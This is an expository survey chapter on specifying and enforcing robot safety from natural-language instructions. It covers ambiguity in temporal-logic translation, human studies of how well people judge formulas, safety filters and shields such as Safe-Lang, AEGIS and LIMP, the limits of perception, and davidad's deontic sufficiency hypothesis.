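Even a perfect translator needs a sentence with one meaning. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, discuss the instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". The phrase "while avoiding A" may belong only to "reach C" or to the whole of "reach B or reach C". The two readings give

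$$\varphi_1 = \Diamond_{[0,10]} B \ \vee\ \big(\Diamond_{[0,10]} C \wedge \Box_{[0,10]} \neg A\big),$$

$$\varphi_2 = \Diamond_{[0,10]} (B \vee C)\ \wedge\ \Box_{[0,10]} \neg A.$$

Suppose A is the rug where the child is playing, B is the table and C is the worktop. Under $\varphi_1$ the robot may carry the kettle across the rug as long as it goes to the table. Under $\varphi_2$ it must stay off the rug whether it goes to the table or the worktop. The words, the grounding and the grammar are the same in both cases.

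Most translators pick one reading of an ambiguous instruction and discard the others. Fushimi and colleagues' software keeps several of the most plausible parses and turns each into a formula. It merges parses that lead to the same formula and adds their scores, so the user sees only differences that change the formula. It can also show a trajectory for each remaining formula and let the user choose among them. The scores come from a parser and measure how plausible each reading is as English, not whether following it would be dangerous, for example by taking boiling water past a child.

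In this example, the robot could also follow the stricter formula, $\varphi_2$, without asking which reading was meant. Every trajectory that satisfies $\varphi_2$ also satisfies $\varphi_1$, so the robot would obey the instruction on either reading. However, it may have to take a longer route, or give up if the only way to the table crosses the rug. This approach doesn't work for every ambiguity, since two readings can each allow something that the other forbids.

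Another approach, used in *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), is to ask for help only when the translation is uncertain. It comes with a statistical guarantee on how often the final formula is right. The guarantee depends on example translations that reflect how a particular user understands ambiguous instructions, so it may fail if somebody else uses the robot. For example, one parent may say "stay away from the stove until dinner" and mean only that the robot should not go near it, while the other also wants the kettle kept away.

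### From formulas to movements

Safe behaviour requires more than a correct formula. Zhan and colleagues' SENTINEL, discussed earlier under temporal logic, tests language models at three levels. First, the model translates a safety rule into LTL, and software checks whether the formula is equivalent to the researchers' own. Second, the model writes a plan, and software checks it against the rules. Third, a simulator carries out the model's actions, and software checks what happened.

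| Model | Equivalent formulas | Safe plans | Safe trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 89.9% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 91.9% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 86.5% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 96.5% | 34.9% |

Subtracting one column from another would be misleading, because the trajectory tests used different tasks and a different simulator from the other two. The first column also counts rules, while the other two count plans and runs. A plan can also be safe when the model has mistranslated the rule, because the wrong formula and the right one often allow the same ordinary plan.

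Scores within a column can be compared fairly because all five models were given the same test. The models that translated rules best also tended to write the safest plans, and Zhan and colleagues regard correct interpretation as a prerequisite for safe planning. The ranking changes in the last column. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best formulas and plans, but only about a third of its trajectories were safe, roughly half the rate of GPT-5.5. Zhan and colleagues attribute many of the unsafe trajectories to details such as the coordinates a model supplies for a movement, and to low-level controllers that lack safety checks.

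### Can people tell whether a formula is right?

Benchmarks include reference formulas to check a translation against, but a household has only the instruction it gave, so somebody has to confirm that the formula matches it. Researchers often say people can do this because formulas, unlike neural networks, are "interpretable". In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic made a system interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than the papers' own authors.

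They then ran a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw a map for a game of capture the flag and an STL specification for the blue team's movements. Blue had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into the red players, who never moved. The participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game. If not, they had to say whether no plan could satisfy it or some plan that satisfied it would lose. A household faces much the same question when it judges whether every trajectory a formula allows would keep the child safe.

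The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking one of the three answers at random would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The participants leaned towards approval. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, instead of considering all the plans that the rules allowed. This is the more dangerous kind of error because it lets a faulty rule through.

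Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the participants who had it were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Presenting the specifications as formulas, decision trees or indented English text made no significant difference. Participants preferred the text but were no better at judging it, so unfamiliar symbols weren't the only difficulty.

Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman et al., 2022), which had tested students and researchers who already knew LTL. Participants made many mistakes when translating English into formulas, especially with "eventually" and "until", but did fairly well when translating formulas into English. They were also better at judging whether a single trace satisfied a formula than the capture-the-flag players were at judging whole specifications. Some of that difference comes from their training and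 from having two answers to choose from instead of three, but judging one example is also easier than thinking of every example a formula allows.

The same laboratory tried to help people with the harder task in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 55 people for a similar game and asked them only whether a specification was valid. One group answered directly. The other two had to draw three winning routes before they could call a specification valid, or one losing route before they could call it invalid. In one of these two groups, the software rejected any route that broke the specification.

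| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. These figures exclude eight people who the researchers judged had given up. Without feedback, about a third of the routes people drew broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate.

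The routes people drew help to explain why drawing helped so little. People who wrongly approved an invalid specification were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They understood the rules well enough to find three legitimate winning routes, but finding them took attention away from the losing route that the rules also allowed. One participant took the opposite approach: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." Hurley and colleagues think people with practice in finding loopholes, such as lawyers and compliance officers, might do better than experts in logic. They also suggest using software to find routes that only just satisfy a formula and show them to the person checking it.

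Notation may affect how well people understand a specification. In *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024), 20 people with a scientific or technical education answered 65.0% of questions correctly when a robot's task was described by one long formula and 86.3% when it was described by several short formulas in layers. The researchers first excluded people with low scores because they judged that these people didn't understand temporal logic. The results therefore show that layers help people who can already read formulas, which most people in households can't do.

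These studies used games and block-sorting in a single session, with little at stake. Someone who works with one robot for years might learn to read its rules much better. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) responds to the user studies differently, arguing that in engineering practice either experts write the formulas or software derives them from data. That is a fair description of traffic rules for automated cars, where a team can spend months on one set of formulas, but it is less useful to a family that wants to add a rule quickly.

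Experts also need help writing correct formulas. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes how researchers with a background in logic wrote STL formulas for dangerous traffic situations. They used a tool that generates example signals for a formula, which helped them see where their drafts differed from what they meant. They revised the formulas several times before they were satisfied.

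### Translating the formula back into words

If people find formulas hard to judge, software could turn the formula back into English for them to read. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) does this with a fixed set of phrases, so no language model can add anything to the translation. Given "Bring the green plush toy to the whiteboard in front of it", the robot shows the user which objects it has matched to the sentence and the steps it plans to take, in order. The user confirms them or says what is wrong, and a language model then writes a new formula. This lets the user notice when the robot has picked the wrong whiteboard. It works less well for prohibitions, because a list of steps doesn't show what else the formula allows. In Siu and colleagues' test, people judged specifications shown as English text no more accurately than the others.

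Other systems use software instead of the user to compare the two versions. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), one model translates the sentence into a formula, the formula back into a sentence, and the new sentence into a second formula. If the formulas aren't equivalent, at least one of the translations has changed the meaning, and a language model tries to find which one.

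The converse doesn't hold, because an ambiguity can survive the round trip when the English in the middle is ambiguous too. Suppose the household meant the robot to stay off the rug in all cases, but the translator chose $\varphi_1$. Translating $\varphi_1$ back into English might well give "reach the table or reach the worktop while avoiding the rug", which is almost exactly what the household said. Translating that sentence again gives $\varphi_1$, so the check finds no mismatch even though the robot may still cross the rug.

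*VeriTrans* (2026) describes its round trip as a test of whether the system is consistent with itself, not of whether sentence and formula are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) likewise notes that a round trip isn't always a reliable guide to whether the first translation was correct. *claimcheck* (2026) reports a comparison in which a model that read the original and the formal version side by side did better than a round trip, scoring 0.85 against 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The texts were mathematical statements, so the gap may differ for robot instructions.

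Translating the formula back into natural language is more useful for deciding when to withhold it. In *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a language model scores how well the back-translation matches the original sentence, and the software withholds the formula if the score is too low. In one case the back-translation scored 95 out of 100 for its logic but 40 for its time limits, and the user received no formula. A household would then have to rephrase its rule, which is better than having the robot follow the wrong one.

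### Simulations, counterexamples and distinguishing examples

A simulation lets people judge a robot's behaviour without reading anything. But a planner normally shows only one sensible trajectory out of the many that satisfy the formula. If the shortest route to the table happens to avoid the rug, the simulations for $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ look the same, and the household will approve either formula.

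A counterexample is a specific trajectory that breaks a formula, and it is very good at revealing faults in a robot's behaviour. Zhan and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.7 revise its actions up to three times after feedback. The share of safe trajectories rose by 10.8 percentage points when the feedback was counterexamples from the formal checker, compared with 5.2 points when it was comments from a second copy of the model acting as judge. The judge missed the problem in nearly 83% of the unsafe trajectories. In one task, a spoon had been left in the microwave. The judge overlooked it in all three rounds, while the formal checker's feedback led the robot to remove the spoon before heating the food.

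The checker found the spoon because the researchers had written a rule against running the microwave with metal inside. If a translator had omitted that rule or got it wrong, the checker would have missed the problem. Counterexamples like this show where the robot violates the formula, but the household also needs to know where the formula fails to match its wishes.

For that it needs examples on which two candidate formulas disagree. Two versions of the stove rule from the discussion of temporal logic were

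$$\mathit{in}\ \,\mathcal{U}\ \neg \mathit{on} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Box\big((\mathit{in} \wedge \bigcirc\neg \mathit{in}) \rightarrow \neg \mathit{on}\big).$$

Software can look for a trace that satisfies only one of the two candidate formulas. For example, it might find one in which the robot starts with the stove off, lights it and walks out. Almost anyone would say that this is unacceptable, so the formula that allows it can be ruled out without anyone having to read either formula.

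*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) turns this into a complete method. The software lists every formula up to a certain size that is consistent with the user's answers so far, sometimes millions of them. It takes its current preferred formula and another candidate, finds a trace that one accepts and the other rejects, and asks the user about that trace. The answer eliminates at least one of the two, along with every other formula inconsistent with it. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the software drops the other candidate without asking.

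In the paper's example, a robot has to deliver each object it picks up before it picks up another. At one stage, the leading candidate formula requires only that every pickup is followed by a later delivery. The software shows the user a sequence in which the robot picks up two objects in a row and then makes a delivery. The user rejects it, and the correct formula becomes the leading candidate. The user can also give a hint in words, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup", which guides where the software looks first. The software needed 16 answers to find the formula with the hint and 20 without it.

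Roy and Huang prove that the method finds the intended formula, or an equivalent one, if the formula is within the size limit and the software compares all the competing formulas. In tests with 36 formulas, it did so every time. It started with ten labelled traces and needed 6.2 more answers on average, or 2.5 if it asked only about traces possible in the robot's surroundings.

This remedy is the most promising. People judge one example at a time, which they do better than judging a whole specification, and the method selects examples that they tend not to think of. It would also expose the ambiguity about the rug, because a robot that crosses the rug on its way to the table satisfies only one of $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$.

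But nobody has yet shown that it works with people. In Roy and Huang's experiments, a program played the user and always answered correctly. The software discards every formula that conflicts with an answer, so a single mistake by a tired parent would permanently eliminate the right one. The traces also contain only the propositions in the robot's vocabulary. If there is no proposition for a tablecloth that hangs within the child's reach, no question will involve one, and the household could answer every question correctly and still get a rule that lets the robot put the kettle on the cloth.

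## Systems in which language names a hazard and mathematics enforces the limit

A formula with no proposition for a tablecloth can't protect a child from one, but someone in the household might notice the cloth and tell the robot to stay away from it. The robot can keep the same formula, "stay out of the forbidden region", because the instruction only has to add the area around the cloth to that region.

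Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, built a system called Safe-Lang that works this way. They tested it on a small wheeled robot that had to cross a room where caution tape closed off part of the floor. A person told the robot, "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape." The system then took these steps:

1. A vision-language model, here an object detector that accepts any description, found the taped area in the camera image and drew a box around it.
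2. The software used the camera's depth measurements to project the box onto the floor plan.
3. It added this patch of floor, $B$, to the forbidden region $F$, which already contained the walls and other solid obstacles: $F_{\text{new}} = F_{\text{old}} \cup B$.
4. Reachability analysis found the positions and headings from which the robot might no longer be able to keep out of $F_{\text{new}}$. To save time, the software started from its previous result.
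5. An ordinary planner drove the robot. Whenever the robot reached the edge of this larger unsafe set, the filter replaced the planner's command with the one that steered away best.

Santos and colleagues compared this system with two versions that had no filter.

| Version | Time to reach the goal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with a map of solid obstacles | 17.6 s | Drove through the taped area |
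| Same planner, with the taped area on its map | never arrived | Hit a solid obstacle |
| Safe-Lang | 26.2 s | Avoided both; the filter was in control 29% of the time |

The planner in the middle row failed even though its map included the taped area, so the filter made a difference. In simulation, a robot using the filter without language drove over an expensive rug, because a rug is flat and a map of solid obstacles shows it as free floor.

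The system is sensitive to wording. In a simulated home gym, it marked an area 0.83 times the correct size when told to avoid the "floormat and weights", but one four times too large when told to avoid the "exercise station". Timing matters too, because the filter took three seconds to update, long enough for the simulated robot to travel three metres at top speed. When the command came 12 seconds into the trip, the robot could no longer avoid the area completely, and the filter could only steer it out as fast as possible.

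The formula in step 3 also only adds to the forbidden region. If someone rolls up the rug, the robot will keep avoiding the floor where it was until something else removes that patch from the region.

### A filter between a VLA and an arm

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put a barrier-function filter called AEGIS between a VLA and a robot arm. A vision-language model receives the task and a picture and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton", so nobody has to point out the hazard. A detector finds the carton, depth cameras measure its surface, and the software computes the smallest ellipsoid that contains the measured points. Another ellipsoid surrounds the gripper. The function $h$ is the gap between the two, and the filter keeps it from becoming negative. This calculation takes about a third of a millisecond.

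To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to 16 of the LIBERO tasks and has 1,600 trials. The VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ avoided all collisions in 17.1% of trials alone and in 68.9% with AEGIS. When the arm could move but not rotate its gripper, the figures were 18.7% and 77.9%. With rotation allowed, task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm no longer knocked over objects that then hid its target. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. They observe that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training, such as unusually high ones, and the VLA may not recover.

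The proof guarantees that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, provided that the system identifies the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids completely enclose both the obstacle and the gripper. Yet the robot collided with something in 31% of the trials with full movement. Sometimes the model named the wrong object or the detector put it in the wrong place. Sometimes the ellipsoid was too small, because the software discards the outermost 20% of the measured points as noise. On a kettle, those points could include the tip of the spout. The elbow and other parts of the arm also hit things because the barrier function covers only the gripper, a problem that better vision would not fix.

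SafeLIBERO's obstacles stay still. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) added moving ones, which force the filter to update the obstacle's position at every step.

### A small network that software can check

The proof behind AEGIS covers the filter but not the VLA, which is far too large for current verification software. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) split the robot's policy in two so that software could check the part that chooses the action. A large network converts the image and instruction into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units then uses this list and readings from a safety sensor, such as 11 distances measured by lidar (a laser rangefinder), to choose the action.

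The safety properties refer only to the sensor readings. One property might forbid "forward" whenever the distance straight ahead is too short. The verification software looks for regions of possible inputs where the small network satisfies the property for every list the large network could send. In those regions, a misread instruction may take the robot to the wrong place, but it can't make the robot drive into a wall that the lidar has measured.

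In three simulated settings, the software certified between 79% and 99% of the possible inputs. This certificate is statistical, giving 99.99% confidence that the small network is wrong in at most 0.5% of the certified region. Outside that region, a second program checks each action while the robot is moving and replaces it if necessary. With this protection, no simulated trials had violations, compared with up to 2.7% without it. Success rates fell most for a controller based on a VLA, from 80.1% to 68.2%.

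In tests on a real wheeled robot, the collision rate over 18 trials was zero with the protection and 27.8% without it. The robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time in both cases. Eighteen trials without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15%, so most of the assurance has to come from the verification.

That assurance covers only what appears in the sensor readings. If the simulated robot's 11 lidar rays spread evenly over a half circle, neighbouring rays are 18 degrees apart, leaving a 31 cm gap at one metre where a chair leg could go undetected. Corsi and colleagues also exclude hazards that depend on what things are, such as a glass near the edge of a table. In their design, language sets the task but does not affect the safety limits.

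### Shields and plans made from formulas

A temporal formula can include context that a distance leaves out. Rodríguez and Sánchez, in *SafeTap*, used a language model to turn commands such as "Trot slowly and turn left" into a gait, a speed and a direction for a simulated four-legged robot. Their rules included

$$\Box(\mathit{terrain} = \mathit{slippery} \rightarrow \mathit{speed} \le 3),$$

with speed on a scale from 0 to 15. Others banned galloping on steep slopes and jumping on a low battery. From these formulas, software built a *shield*, a safety filter that checks each proposed action against a temporal specification and replaces the action if it would lead to a violation. The construction treats the surroundings as an opponent that may change the terrain or the slope at the worst moment. A shield also has a memory, so it can enforce a rule such as "stop if the robot has been slipping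 for several steps".

Over 480 simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each, the robot broke the rules 495 times when a person gave the commands and 560 times when a language model did. The count fell to 356 when the planning model received another model's explanations of why its commands were unsafe. With the shield, it was zero in all three conditions. A correctly built shield should prevent every violation in this test, because the simulator supplied the terrain information. A real robot on a kitchen floor would have to detect whether the tiles were wet.

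*Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*, by Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, describes LIMP, a system that accounts for hazards before the robot sets off. LIMP translates an instruction into a temporal logic formula, then searches images from an earlier tour of the building for the objects mentioned. If several objects match, it uses descriptions such as "in front of the toy" to choose between them. The planner treats the area around anything the robot must avoid as a solid obstacle.

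LIMP was tested on 150 instructions in five real environments. On the 39 that combined descriptions of where things were with requirements about order or avoidance, 79% of its plans satisfied every requirement, compared with 38% for two systems in which a language model directly wrote the plan or a program. But on 25 instructions with looser wording, such as a request to put something on the yellow sofa for a speaker who likes fruit, one of those two systems succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 76% for LIMP, whose translator was not designed to work out which objects would satisfy an unstated wish. LIMP also assumes that nothing moves between the tour and the task, so its map doesn't include a child who walks in afterwards.

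### What the guarantees depend on

In symbols, the labelling function $L$ takes a physical state $x$ to its set of true propositions:

$$L : X \to 2^{AP},$$

where $X$ is the set of states, $AP$ the set of propositions and $2^{AP}$ the set of all subsets of $AP$. A robot never has $x$ itself. It has an observation $o$, such as a camera image, and calculates an estimate $\hat{L}(o)$. A correct shield for a rule $\varphi$ guarantees that

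$$\hat{L}(o_0),\ \hat{L}(o_1),\ \hat{L}(o_2),\ \ldots \quad \text{satisfies } \varphi,$$

while the household needs $L(x_0), L(x_1), L(x_2), \ldots$ to satisfy $\varphi$. If the estimated labels are always right, the two sequences are the same and the guarantee applies to the real kitchen. If a label is wrong, the guarantee may not apply.

A weaker condition is enough for an avoidance rule. Let $F$ be the dangerous region and $\hat{F}$ the region that the software has marked. If $F \subseteq \hat{F}$, a robot that stays out of $\hat{F}$ also stays out of $F$. Marking too much floor around the "exercise station" therefore slows the robot or blocks its way, but leaving the spout of a kettle unmarked can cause a burn.

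When a label gives permission instead of naming a hazard, wrongly reporting it becomes the dangerous error. A robot that may leave once the stove is off could leave while it is still on if its camera wrongly reports "off". Planning software often treats any fact missing from its list as false, but *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* points out that failing to detect an object is not evidence that it is absent.

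Each of the five systems has its own version of this condition.

| System | What the mathematics covers | What the robot's perception must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-Lang | The robot stays out of the marked area | The marked area covers the whole hazard, and the update finishes in time |
| AEGIS | The gripper stays clear of the obstacle's ellipsoid | The model names the right obstacle, and the ellipsoid encloses all of it |
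| Corsi and colleagues' small network | It never chooses a forbidden movement for a certified reading | The lidar or position readings are accurate |
| SafeTap | The robot's actions satisfy the formulas | The labels for terrain, slope and battery are correct |
| LIMP | The planned path satisfies the formula | The map shows the right objects, and nothing has moved |

Even a good detector will probably fail at some point if the robot uses it often enough. Suppose it misses a hazard in 1% of encounters, and the encounters are independent. The probability of at least one miss in 50 encounters is

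$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39,$$

or about 39%. After 69 encounters, a miss is more likely than not. To keep the probability below 1% over 50 encounters, the detector could miss only about one hazard in 5,000.

A miss doesn't always cause an accident, because the robot may stay clear anyway. Real encounters are not independent either. If all 50 involve the same glass door, and the detector either always sees that door or never does, the chance of any miss is only 1%. But a robot that misses the door once will miss it all 50 times.

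For some judgements, a miss rate of 1% is optimistic. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested whether eleven vision-language models could tell from images that a robot arm had disturbed an object it was supposed to leave alone. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of 250 violations. Several others detected almost none because they nearly always reported no violation. Newer models such as Gemini Robotics ER 2 were not tested.

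Even so, dividing the work this way removes some of the errors that occur when a VLA is instructed to "keep away from the child". If the VLA ignores the instruction or reverses its meaning, the filter will still block movement toward the child. Other errors move into perception, since the robot now depends on a detector to find the child instead of on whatever the VLA learned about children. That is an improvement in one respect, because engineers can test a detector on thousands of pictures without moving a robot arm, and can enlarge the marked region to allow for the detector's typical errors.

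The division doesn't help when neither a person nor a model has named the hazard, or when someone has set the minimum distance too low. It also doesn't correct errors in the robot's own model, such as the missing elbow in AEGIS.

### Learning the forbidden region from examples

Some hazards are easy to recognise but hard to mark on a map. A spill, for instance, depends on how liquid moves inside a tilted container. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), the robot learns such a forbidden region from labelled examples. A neural network called a *world model* compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the *latent state* $z$, and predicts how $z$ will change with each action. A classifier $\ell$, trained on examples labelled safe or unsafe, then defines the forbidden set:

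$$F = \{\, z \mid \ell(z) < 0 \,\}.$$

A *latent safety filter* runs reachability analysis on the world model's predictions, so nobody has to write equations for the liquid. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user change the forbidden set while the robot is working, by supplying a picture of what to avoid. It then forbids any state whose latent representation is similar enough to that of the picture.

Tabbara and colleagues trained a filter that takes the constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". In a simulated task of moving a block, the filter cut the collision rate from 76% to 46%, but it also cut the task completion rate from 100% to 40%. The filter did respond to the words. In a separate test, the arm touched the named object in 26% of trials and an unnamed one in 74%. When the researchers replaced both objects with ones the filter had not seen in training, collisions with the named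 object rose to 52%.

Poor vision does not explain all of these collisions, because the rate was also 46% when the simulator supplied the exact position of every object. The filter's estimate of which actions are safe is learned and can be wrong, so Tabbara and colleagues claim no guarantee. AEGIS, by contrast, comes with a proof that the gripper will move safely if the ellipsoid is correct.

World models can also predict the wrong future in unfamiliar situations. According to *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a filter may then fail to prevent even the kinds of failure it learned about in training. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a filter that helped a real Unitree G1 humanoid avoid obstacles using only its camera. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters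 for World Models* (2026) examines how much unnecessary caution the compression causes. If a full cup and an empty one produce the same latent state, the filter must treat them alike, so it either stops the robot from tipping the empty cup or lets it tip the full one. The paper compares filters built by adding the safety labels after training the world model, during that training, or through a separate network.

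### What the sensors don't reveal

No amount of labelling helps if the camera image doesn't contain the relevant fact.

| Fact | What a colour camera shows | What else could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The pan is hot | Often nothing until something melts, boils or smokes | An infrared camera or a thermometer |
| The opaque bottle is full | Nothing until it spills | A touch or weight sensor |
| The cup is fragile | Often the material, but perhaps not a fine crack | A person, or knowledge of similar cups |
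| The guest is allergic to peanuts | Nothing | The guest |

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested the first two cases on a real robot arm. The arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and a latent safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. With colour and infrared cameras, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With colour alone, it left the pan on the hotplate in 85% of trials.

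When safe and unsafe images counted equally, a classifier using the colour camera's images detected overheating with 63% accuracy, compared with 98% for infrared. The colour classifier's ordinary accuracy of 87% was misleadingly high because most of the images were safe.

The researchers then trained a world model to predict infrared images from colour ones, and removed the infrared camera before the test. The resulting filter lifted the pan every time. It had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it couldn't measure the temperature, so it acted earlier than necessary and at less consistent temperatures.

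In the other experiment, the arm tipped an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A world model using only the colour camera predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. Kim and colleagues therefore set the filter to intervene at a lower predicted risk, with a target of missing about 12% of spills. With a full bottle, the robot spilled rice in 14% of trials, whether or not it also had a touch sensor. With an empty bottle, where tipping was harmless, the filter allowed the movement in 60% of trials with the touch sensor and 18% without it.

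Caution of this kind is a poor substitute for knowing about an allergy. A robot that had to allow for every possible allergy could serve almost nothing, and neither an infrared camera nor a touch sensor would help it identify the actual one. Someone has to tell the robot about a peanut allergy, and the robot still has to find out whether the sauce contains peanuts.

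## Whether all of robot safety could be stated mathematically

Whether a guest is allergic to peanuts is a physical fact about the guest's body, and whether the sauce contains peanuts is a physical fact about the sauce. If the state included both, "never serve peanuts to someone who is allergic" would be as mathematical as a minimum distance. The same reasoning, applied to every hazard, gives an argument that all of robot safety could be stated mathematically. It has four premises, in which a *history* is a trajectory of the robot and everything around it, including quantities that no designer has listed:

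1. Whether a robot does harm depends only on the physical history, so there is a set $H$ of harmful histories.
2. $H$, or a larger set $\hat{H}$ that contains it, has a finite description.
3. That description refers only to things that the robot's sensors and models can evaluate.
4. A robot that stays outside $\hat{H}$ can still do useful work.

The argument succeeds only if a single set meets all of these conditions, though most are easy to satisfy separately. Suppose a robot can't harm anyone while it is switched off. Then $\hat{H}$ could contain every history in which the robot is on. That description is one line long and easy to evaluate, but a robot that obeys it never does anything. Setting $\hat{H} = H$ forbids nothing harmless, but perhaps nobody can write $H$ down.

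### The same cut with and without consent

Suppose a surgical robot makes the same incision in two patients, one who agreed to the operation and one who refused it. The movements and forces are identical, but the incision is treatment for the first patient and assault for the second. Harm therefore seems to depend on more than the physical events.

The two cuts are alike, but one patient signed a form and the other shook their head, and a history that begins early enough includes that difference. A counterexample to the premise would require two worlds that match in every physical detail, including the patients' brains, with consent in only one of them. Anyone who thinks that what people want and mean depends on physical facts will deny that two such worlds are possible.

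Luck causes a different problem. A robot that races past the child with an open kettle and happens not to spill has harmed nobody, yet most people would call its behaviour unsafe because of what could have happened. This one history doesn't show that. The larger set $\hat{H}$ solves the problem because it can include near misses. A minimum distance, for example, forbids many movements that would have caused no harm.

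People also disagree about what harm is. One parent may count holding the child back by the arm as harm, while the other counts failing to hold the child back as harm. Their views give two sets of harmful actions, $H_1$ and $H_2$. Mathematics could describe either set, but it can't establish which one the robot should avoid. The robot can't avoid both, because once the child reaches for the kettle, every action it could take is in $H_1 \cup H_2$.

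The first premise is therefore plausible for any one standard of harm, but it establishes only that a set exists and does not provide a usable rule.

### Too many hazards to list

Some sets of histories have no finite description. A description is a finite string of symbols, so one can number all possible descriptions. Given an infinite sequence of different histories $x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots$, one can form the set that contains $x_n$ exactly when the set given by description number $n$ does not. This set differs from every set that has a description, so no description fits it.

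That proof matters little in practice, because a robot measures the world with limited precision. If it checks 20 yes-or-no facts about the kitchen once a second for a minute, it can produce $2^{20 \times 60}$, or about $10^{361}$, different records. Any set of these records has a finite description, since one could in principle list its members, but the list might have far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. A set can be specified in practice only if it has a description short enough to write.

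The hazards that Sinha and colleagues consider too numerous to list also vary widely. Turning off a building's electricity is safe only during scheduled maintenance. A robot may pick up a bag of crisps as asked but crush the contents, sweep rubbish under the rug, or make a rude gesture with a dexterous hand. People can also feel unsafe around a robot that isn't causing any hazard, for instance because they can't predict how it will respond to a command. Many of these constraints are easy to write as formulas once somebody has thought of them, but nobody has a test that shows when the list is complete.

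One reply is to learn the forbidden set from data, as latent safety filters do. The trained network is a finite mathematical object, even if it has a billion weights, so it does state the set mathematically. But nobody can read a billion weights and confirm that they describe the right set, so this approach doesn't help anyone who wants formal rules because people can check them.

The other reply is that a few general prohibitions might cover the whole list.

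### Deontic sufficiency and boundaries

The AI researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, proposed something like this for very powerful AI systems in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). In his plan, people and AI systems build a mathematical model of the world, and software verifies that a proposed policy would meet a formal safety specification in that model. The plan relies on the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* ("deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions). According to the hypothesis, there are features of finite trajectories,

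$$f_1(\tau), \ldots, f_n(\tau) \in (-\infty, 0],$$

that people can understand and that meet two conditions. If all the features are near 0, we can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable. And it is feasible, with high probability, to keep them all at 0 using technology within the reach of science. For the kettle, with $h$ as the distance to the child minus half a metre, a feature of this kind would be

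$$f(\tau) = \min\Big\{0,\ \min_t h(x(t))\Big\},$$

which is 0 if the kettle never comes too close and becomes more negative the closer it gets.

The hypothesis covers only existential safety, which means avoiding human extinction and comparable catastrophes. It does not extend to the rest of robot safety, such as preventing a scalded hand. davidad looks for a property that limits the worst outcomes and secures a minimum of good ones, such as everyone having the resources for at least their previous standard of living. He compares it to law, whose bright lines he thinks have done much to reduce bad outcomes. *Safety First*, a post about the same idea, argues that safety may be easier to achieve than getting a system to do everything people want, because it only requires ruling out actively harmful outcomes.

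An obvious objection, which davidad raised himself, is that people judge formal statements poorly even when these are only a few hundred lines long. The capture-the-flag experiments support this, since people did badly with specifications for a small game. He hopes that the right concepts will make the specification surprisingly compact, that people can review it as Google's engineers review billions of lines of code, and that AI assistants can help. He warns, though, that reading the assistants' output can't replace understanding the specification. Code review is a weaker precedent than it looks, because programmers can also run their code and see what goes wrong. He has since described this draft as largely outdated by *Safeguarded AI*, his programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA.

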